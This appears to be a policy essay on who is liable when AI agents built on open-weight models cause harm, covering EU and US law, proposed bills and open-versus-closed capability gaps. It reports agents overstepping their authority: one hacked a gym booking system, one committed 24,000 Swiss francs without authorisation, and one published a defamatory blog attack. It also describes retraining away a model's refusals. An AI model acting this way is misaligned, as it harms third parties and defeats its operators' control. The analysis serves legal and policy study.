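A company that retrains an open-weight model may become the provider of a new model under the EU AI Act. Guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most retraining uses far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle who must make sure that smaller changes comply with the Act, or who must update the model's documentation.

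This leaves a serious gap for open weights, because someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computing power and publish the result without becoming responsible for it as a model provider. The computing power used to change a model reflects the effort involved, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

### The open-source exceptions

The Act exempts AI systems released under free, open-source licences, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". The exception doesn't cover high-risk systems, banned practices or systems subject to Article 50, which include agents that write to people.

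The exemption also doesn't cover components that someone sells or makes money from in other ways, such as paid support. DATUREX reproduces a recital confirming that posting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as making money from it. The agent company therefore can't avoid its duties by giving away the code and charging for the service.

Developers of open-weight models get a separate, partial exemption. They can skip some technical documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as inno3's *Open Source et IA* explains. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. Meta's Llama 4 licence probably fails this test because it restricts what people may use the model for. A developer can therefore lose the exemption by imposing a usage policy meant to prevent harm.

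The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Developers of these models must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice for these developers calls for testing models with tools and agent frameworks, which is useful for open-weight models because it happens before release. The code also relies on monitoring after release, which developers can do little of once people run their own copies.

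One of the two new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, shows how the EU now approaches safeguards on open models. It forbids supplying a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if it is a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider isn't responsible for results that require "significant technical modification". If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The amending regulation mentions open-source release as an example of a release method. Publishing weights remains legal under this approach, but may be illegal if there are no serious safeguards.

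### Compensation for defective products

Victims can't claim damages under the AI Act, but some can under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

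The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who contributes to an agent framework is safe from claims under it. If the agent company builds that volunteer's code into its product, the company is liable for defects in the code. This puts the risk on the business that earns the money and can test the code, and gives it a reason to choose its model carefully.

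It is harder to predict how courts will treat a large developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. The download is free, but the developer offers it for commercial reasons. If courts hold such developers liable for defects in their models, some might stop publishing weights in Europe.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to the agent company even when its retraining falls far below the AI Act's threshold for a new model.

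The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Few people could otherwise afford to prove what went wrong inside a language model. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

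However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If the agent company's product deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. Discrimination, purely financial losses and damage to reputation don't qualify, so an applicant whom the recruiting firm's agent unfairly rejected would have no claim. The directive also doesn't cover the hobbyist, because he or she supplied nothing commercially.

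### Negligence in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so a victim will usually have to sue under older rules. To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the operator owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused their loss. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

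Axios also describes an Australian case that shows what an American negligence claim might involve. A user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A person who lost their place this way could argue that a careful operator would have restricted the agent's tools or required approval before it changed anyone's booking. OpenClaw's approvals are off by default, so a claimant could point to a precaution the operator had but didn't use.

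The operator would reply that nobody could have expected an agent to hack a gym. Negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm, a limit known as proximate cause. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that this rule is hard to apply to agents because the operator can't predict which steps the agent will take and the developer can't predict what the model will produce in response to a new input. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has answered that courts can define the foreseeable harm more generally, because everyone knows that agents sometimes go wrong, even if nobody foresaw this particular failure. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but finds that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame between the operator and the developer.

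Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that it acted autonomously. The law covers all three operators and developers of open weights. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. For example, a developer might point out that it published the model with safeguards and that a stranger removed them.

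### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. It can make an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer was careful. If courts treated AI agents the same way, victims wouldn't have to prove that the operator was negligent.

AI agents don't meet the legal definition of an agent that Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*. That definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, and requires the agent to agree to act for the other person. Software can't legally agree to anything, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The comparison with human agents is still attractive because the problems are similar. Kolt points to the difficulty of supervising someone who knows more than you do, and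 of deciding how much discretion to give them.

Treating the agent as an instrument may sometimes be better for victims than treating it like an employee. An employer is generally not liable when an employee does something unrelated to the job, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao would apply a similar idea when an agent departs from what its user authorised, and would instead hold the developer liable under strict product liability. With a free open-weight model, that could leave the victim suing a foreign company that never dealt with the operator, has disclaimed liability in its licence and can show that someone else changed the model.

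Yao describes an agent that went too far. Sebastian Heyneman had asked it to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman had authorised the agent to negotiate access but not to spend that much. He couldn't pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Strict operator liability would protect the organisers, who couldn't see the agent's instructions, and encourage people to set spending limits.

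Yao also discusses the attack by MJ Rathbun. The operator had authorised the agent to write a blog and respond to people, so publishing a post was within its job even if nobody ordered that post, which is a good reason not to treat the attack as a frolic. But in an American defamation case, the victim would still have to prove that the operator was at fault, for example by carelessly letting the agent publish unchecked accusations about real people.

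In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. If the recruiting firm ran its own local AI agent in the United States, it would face such a claim alone because there would be no software vendor to share it.

### Where proof of causation fails

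Even when the law is clear about who must pay, a victim has to connect the harm to a particular agent and operator. With a fully local agent, the only detailed record is usually on the operator's machine. American courts can order the operator to hand it over and can penalise someone who destroys evidence after a dispute begins. But the victim must first identify the operator, who may have turned off logging or deleted the records long before anyone complained.

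If the court obtains a complete transcript, it may have better evidence than in a case involving several companies. Yao proposes using such transcripts to find where the agent departed from its task. A transcript could show that the operator ordered the harm, ignored a warning or did neither. It wouldn't necessarily show why the model acted as it did, so the operator and the developer could still blame each other.

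Lior argues that "courts need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car goes through a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without studying its software. This inference works well when the result is enough to show that something went wrong, as with a hacked booking system, but less well for the rejected job applicant, who can't tell from the rejection whether the agent discriminated or another candidate was better.

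Proof is hardest when agents delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third. The combination may cause harm even though no person chose it. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts, and the law on employers assumes that someone authorised the worker. Courts can divide liability among several wrongdoers, but they need to know what each contributed.

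Srinivasan recommends a mandatory record of each handoff, a standard way to identify agents, and rules for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. For a home-built agent using open weights, "the developer" could mean the laboratory that trained the model, the maintainers of the framework, or the operator who combined the model and framework. The operator is usually the most sensible choice, since only the operator decided which other agents the coordinating agent could contact.

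### Newer measures aimed at agents

In March 2026 China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks. Employers can enforce these limits because they control their own computers and can discipline staff, so the authorities do not have to find agents in people's homes. The limits apply to OpenClaw, which is a framework, and leave open-weight models available. An employee could in principle get similar results from a different framework, so a lasting rule would have to describe what agents may do on a work computer instead of naming one product.

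An American bill takes a similar approach without a ban. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year from enactment to write standards for using agents securely. Organisations would keep a continuously updated list of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents.

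The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them. The bill would not restrict open weights, and might make businesses more comfortable using them by providing a recognised way to keep track of local agents. It would do nothing about an agent on a private computer. Both this bill and the AI AGENT Act, which would register agents for use on large platforms, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

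The SAFE AI Act would put more of the burden on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Such liability would fall on open-weight developers, who, unlike companies that host their models, can't monitor or fix a model after release. The rule would encourage developers to test more carefully and to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models. It could also make publishing a capable model too risky for any developer with assets to lose, much like a restriction on release. Small or foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts would feel less pressure. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by ending the developer's liability when someone else substantially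 modifies the model, but they would then need to define substantial modification to include removing safeguards, even when that is cheap to do.

### Credit for identifiers and logs

Chan and colleagues suggested that courts consider an operator's safeguards when deciding liability. Negligence law already allows this to some extent, since an operator who limited an agent's powers and kept records can cite this as evidence of reasonable care. A legislature could go further and promise such operators lower damages or protection from some claims.

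This kind of promise would place little burden on honest operators, because OpenClaw already saves transcripts and an operator can create a signing key for free. An innocent operator can also use the log to clear themselves, for example by showing that a hostile email hijacked the agent despite sensible precautions.

But a log can help the victim as easily as the operator. It may contain the evidence that loses the operator's case, so a cautious lawyer might not recommend keeping one for a small credit. An identifier also makes an operator easier to find and sue. The reward would have to outweigh both disadvantages, and if it were deducted from the damages, the victim would be paying for it.

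Identifiers and logs help people find out what happened afterwards, but they don't make an agent safe. Spending limits and approvals can prevent the harm, so an operator should get more credit for requiring approval before the agent moves money than for a signature. Yao's proposed standard for a "reasonable agent" includes both checks on whether the agent is staying within its limits and logs for investigators. Yao directs it at developers, but on an open framework the operator can switch these features off and should be held responsible for doing so.

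Changing who has to prove causation would give operators a better incentive to keep logs, at no loss to the victim. If an operator kept no usable log, a court could presume that the agent caused the harm whenever the other evidence made this plausible. An operator with an intact log could rebut the presumption. The Product Liability Directive uses a similar method against companies that refuse to disclose evidence. The rule would need an exception for trivial or private uses so that it didn't push hobbyists to keep permanent records of their families' letters.

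### Operators who are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay

These incentives depend on the operator expecting to face a claim, and an anonymous operator may not. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then seek an order requiring a website or internet company to identify the defendant, although courts often require evidence that the claim has merit before they unmask a speaker. This might work against an operator who registered an account from a home connection, but it is expensive and can fail if the operator used a false name and hid their network address.

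The law often applies to foreign operators but is hard to enforce against them. The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Regulators can fine a company with European offices or customers, but they have little power over someone running an agent at home in another country. The Product Liability Directive makes importers and certain other intermediaries liable for foreign manufacturers' defective products, but there may be no importer when a customer downloads an agent directly from abroad.

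Even an operator who lives nearby and admits everything may have no money to pay damages. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, since it would protect assets they don't have. Agents make this problem worse because a person with a cheap computer can use one to harm many people.

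Governments could require insurance, as they do for cars. The insurer would pay the victim even if the operator couldn't, and might charge less to operators who kept logs, used approvals and limited their agents' access to money. Such discounts would give operators a financial reason to take precautions that courts can only judge after harm occurs. But insurers would need data on how often agents cause losses, and many agents built on the same popular model could fail in the same way at once.

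Compulsory car insurance also depends on number plates and police who check them, but nobody can see whether an agent run at home is insured. A bank or large platform could require proof of insurance before letting an agent make payments, which would apply to the agents most likely to cause financial losses. The agent company could also include insurance in its price. Neither measure would reach an operator who breaks into systems or has an agent pose as a person on websites, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes.

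Victims of uninsured and untraced drivers can often claim from a common fund. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays them with money that insurers collect from insured drivers. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to use similar schemes when no business is liable or the liable business cannot pay. A fund for agent victims could compensate people without first finding the operator, but someone would have to establish that an agent caused the loss, and the fund would not deter operators. Governments would also have to decide whether to charge insured operators, sellers of agents or developers of open-weight models. It would be hard to collect money from developers abroad who give their models away.

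## Do such agents make provider-centred governance unenforceable?

Provider-centred governance depends on the company that runs a model to identify, monitor, restrict or stop agents. Some writers argue that downloadable models have made this approach unenforceable. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, gives the fullest version of the argument, in a review of research on AI that runs on people's own devices. It rests on four premises:

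1. The main controls on AI need an intermediary, usually the company that serves the model.
2. Users can do without an intermediary.
3. People who intend harm will do without one.
4. Nobody else can fill the gap.

Sokhansanj supports the last premise with an example. To learn whether someone is using a local model to analyse private data or make harmful deepfakes, authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which would be impractical and violate people's rights.

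Writers on computer security have made similar arguments about hacking. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about criminals running a capable model in private than about a stronger model that its developer keeps under control. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the newsletter Risky Business argued that nobody can now limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users, agreeing with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

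Critics who call provider-centred governance unenforceable could mean that providers' rules miss some agents, that determined misusers can escape the rules, or that the rules are worthless. These claims need different evidence, and critics don't always say which one they are making. Sokhansanj writes that restrictions "can no longer be enforced solely through centralized commercial providers", which implies only that the rules miss some agents. But Sokhansanj makes a much stronger claim in the same article, that "top-down regulation generally fails when applied to local AI".

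### What Sokhansanj proposes instead

Sokhansanj would replace some central control with voluntary tools. One is an "ethical runtime environment", a layer of software around a local model that checks for tampering and stops the model when it crosses limits the user has set. A therapist could use it to block content that might harm vulnerable patients, and a parent could use it to limit what a child's assistant does. Users could change these limits or turn them off.

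Open-source communities would also agree on ways to label AI-made content, and would enforce them through reputation and peer review. Others could scan public code repositories for early signs of dangerous projects.

The policy proposals draw on "polycentric governance", an idea that the political economist Elinor Ostrom applied to climate change. Regulators, standards bodies, model repositories, professions and unions would each make rules at their own level and copy what works elsewhere. Sokhansanj would also create legal "safe harbours", which protect developers and users from some liability if they take defined precautions. Ohio already does this for organisations that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. Critics say such laws can give powerful companies blanket immunity.

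Most of these measures depend on cooperation, so they have the same weakness as providers' rules. Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing harmful requests can also turn off its runtime environment. The proposals would do more to help honest operators avoid accidents. Sokhansanj calls them a starting point and expects many to be hard to put into practice.

### Do controls need an intermediary?

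Account checks, monitoring and suspension need a provider, but the refusals that a developer trains into a model come with the download. Sokhansanj tested these refusals in May 2025 by sending the same prompts to hosted models and to models running on a laptop. The hosted models refused to write election disinformation, except for one that refused only when the election was French. The local models generally complied.

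When Sokhansanj asked for violent political content, however, most of the local models refused too. The exception was a model that someone had retrained to remove its refusals. This was an informal test of a few prompts, but it suggests that some safeguards work without an intermediary if the operator does not alter them.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

An operator who gives up closed models has to accept weaker ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

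Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Some other comparisons give a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and found its overall abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public benchmarks, in which case the lag on real work could be longer than three months.

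Hacking has attracted the most attention. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had already reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

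In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The simulated attacks are closer to an agent's work because the model must plan and act over many steps, but AISI had fewer of them and treats that result as weaker evidence. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

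These estimates are for the best open-weight models, which are usually too large for a home computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows how much capability an operator loses by using less hardware. On a general index of ability, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model. The best that would run on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that would run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

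Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a fully local agent on a gaming computer could be up to a year behind the frontier, four times Raschka's figure.

### What the lag buys

Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models gain it in July. For six months, providers can watch for misuse while trusted defenders use the ability to find and fix weaknesses. From July, anyone with suitable hardware can use it too, and the lag protects people only from abilities that closed models have gained since January.

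Anthropic tried to use such a period when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that it was also strong at building complete attacks. Epoch's index puts it slightly below Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in this account, but 10,000 discoveries in about four months would be a substantial gain for defenders.

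Finding a software flaw protects users only after the maker fixes it and they install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox fix and the update that delivers it to users.

The lag does not help against harm that needs only the abilities open-weight models already have, such as fraudulent letters or an attack like MJ Rathbun's. Controlling the next closed model would not make either harder.

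### How many agents run without a provider?

Nobody seems to have counted the agents that run on local models. The available figures mostly describe how people use open-weight models, and many people use them through a hosting service.

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, so 29% used only open models. The survey's headline figures don't separate developers who run a model themselves from those who pay a company to run it.

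Mozilla also reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter had open weights. All of that traffic went through a provider, so open-weight models can become very popular without reducing the number of agents that have an intermediary.

Agents process a lot of text, so their operators have a reason to look for cheaper models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* estimates that an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat. Many users have chosen Chinese models that cost a fifth to a twentieth as much as American ones. Users who pay for each call still have a provider, but it may be in another country with different rules.

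Running a model at home can be expensive and difficult. When Mozilla asked developers about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 23% named the difficulty of deploying or hosting a model, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. This suggests that many people who are satisfied with an open-weight model would still prefer someone else to run it.

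Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw*, a guide to moving an agent off a closed model, recommends hosted open-weight models as the quickest way to get a capable agent running again. For privacy, full control and no per-request charges, it recommends running a model locally with llama.cpp. NVIDIA lists a 4-billion-parameter local model for OpenClaw that fits on a graphics card with only 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory, though the model is much smaller than Kimi K3.

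Local use of AI models may be growing. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, an article from Mozilla.ai, reports that rising cloud prices in 2026 led more teams to return to local models. Tunguz, an investor, tried local models for five weeks and found they could handle about half of his daily work. That is one person's experience, but the tasks included scheduling meetings and drafting emails, both typical jobs for a personal agent.

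Some policy advice would speed up the move to locally run agents. Krejsa and von Davier (2025), in *Agents of Change*, expected agents to spread from large data centres to company servers and personal devices. They recommended incentives for businesses to support local AI, partly because it lets organisations keep sensitive data on site. A government that took this advice would be deliberately reducing the share of agents that providers can oversee.

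The evidence is enough to show that providers' coverage is incomplete, but not how incomplete. Most agents probably still use a provider.

### Will people who intend harm avoid providers?

Some malicious users will run their own models to avoid oversight, but Sokhansanj's own evidence includes groups that had the resources to do so and still used a service whose provider could monitor them. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hostile groups, including some with Russian and North Korean state support, had tried to use GPT-4 to research software flaws, deceive people and write code.

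This example dates from early 2024, when open-weight models were much weaker and avoiding a provider meant giving up more capability. Sokhansanj notes that by mid-2025 some local models had overtaken the GPT-4 of 2024. The evidence is also biased towards misusers who stayed with a provider, because those are the ones a provider can catch. A group that used a local model in the same month would probably not have appeared in the report.

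Using the developers' advertised prices for hosted models, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone trying to cause harm cheaply might therefore leave a strict provider for a cheaper one without running a model on their own hardware. The new provider could still suspend the account if it monitored its customers and chose to act.

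Sokhansanj acknowledges that misuse of local AI is hard to track and that the case against local AI relies on extrapolating from AI risks in general. The evidence supports the claim that a determined misuser can escape providers' rules by accepting a weaker model or using expensive hardware, but it doesn't show that most misusers do so.

### How much harm could providers prevent?

Suppose providers cover 90% of agents, but the other 10% cause half of all the harm. If the total harm is 100 units, providers that prevented every harm by the agents they serve would remove 50 units and leave 50. More generally:

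share of harm removed = share caused by covered agents × share of that harm providers prevent

In this example, providers control 90% of agents but can reach only half of the harm, because the average agent outside their control causes nine times as much harm as the average agent inside it. If providers caught only 60% of the harm within their reach, they would remove 30% of the total (0.5 × 0.6). A regulator who knew only that providers covered 90% of agents could badly overestimate what the rules achieve.

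Strict rules can also push some operators to switch to local models. If this brought back a fifth of the harm that providers blocked, even perfect control would remove only 40 units.

The result is quite different if most harm is accidental. An honest operator's agent can delete the wrong files wherever its model runs, so agents inside and outside providers' control should cause accidents roughly in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 80 of the 100 units are accidental, and providers cover 90% of agents as before. Covered agents then cause 72 units of accidental harm and the others cause 8. Even if all 20 units of deliberate harm come from agents outside providers' control, perfect provider control would still remove 72 of the 100 units.

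Default settings can also reduce accidents among agents that providers can't reach. Suppose every framework required approval for risky commands by default, which OpenClaw does not, and honest operators left the setting on. If the setting prevented half of all accidents, it would remove 40 units without any help from providers, including 4 from agents they don't control.

| Harm removed, out of 100 units | All harm is deliberate, and half comes from agents outside providers' control | 80% of harm is accidental, and all deliberate harm comes from agents outside providers' control |
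|---|---|---|
| Perfect provider control | 50 | 72 |
| Safer defaults alone | 0 | 40 |
| Both | 50 | 76 |
| Harm left with both | 50 | 24 |

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real shares. But carelessness is clearly common. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, although the agent's control program was meant to accept connections only from the same machine. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws.

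The paper attributes these exposures to misconfigured software, cloud installations and operators who deliberately opened their agents to the internet, so better defaults would prevent only some of them. An attacker can also take over an exposed agent and use it to cause deliberate harm, even if its operator isn't malicious. Reducing careless mistakes would therefore reduce deliberate harm too, an effect the calculation leaves out.

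Providers' rules have some value under both sets of assumptions. They would be worthless only if the agents that providers serve caused almost no harm, or if nearly every operator whom providers blocked found another way to cause the same harm. The first is hard to believe after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The second would require operators who caused harm by accident to switch to agents outside providers' control, and most honest operators would have no reason to.

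Adding up harm in this way is less useful for catastrophes. If a single agent could help cause mass deaths, a rule that stopped 99 such agents out of 100 might still fail. Providers' rules would have some value, but governments couldn't rely on them once the weights were public.

### Dividing responsibility

Many defenders of open weights reject the idea that only a provider can prevent harm. One of them, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls.

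On this view, a model's developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to publish. A repository such as Hugging Face is responsible for showing where a model came from and checking the files it hosts. Whoever builds the model into a product decides which data and tools it can reach, which actions need approval and what the product records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

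Buytaert compares this with road safety, where no single party prevents every accident but each has a duty suited to what it controls. The government sets standards for cars, drivers have to pass a test, and bars need licences. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

Dividing responsibility by control works well when a company sells an agent, because the company chooses the agent's permissions and victims can usually find the company. It works less well for a fully local agent, because most of the responsibility then falls on the operator, whom nobody else may be able to identify.

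Banks, websites and cloud companies still control some of what the agent can do, as long as it needs their services. In the first example, perfect provider control left 50 units. If these checks prevented a quarter of them, 37.5 would remain. Some of the checks would also work on operators who had switched to local models to escape a provider.

Buytaert accepts that responsibility after the fact may not be enough for the most serious dangers. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, publishing it could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert would let a government block publication only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophe much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or website.

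As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophe that much easier, but expected one to do so eventually. The test covers mass deaths and comparable disasters, and explicitly excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. Buytaert would therefore allow publication of a model that helped many fraudsters, and rely on the other parties to limit the damage.
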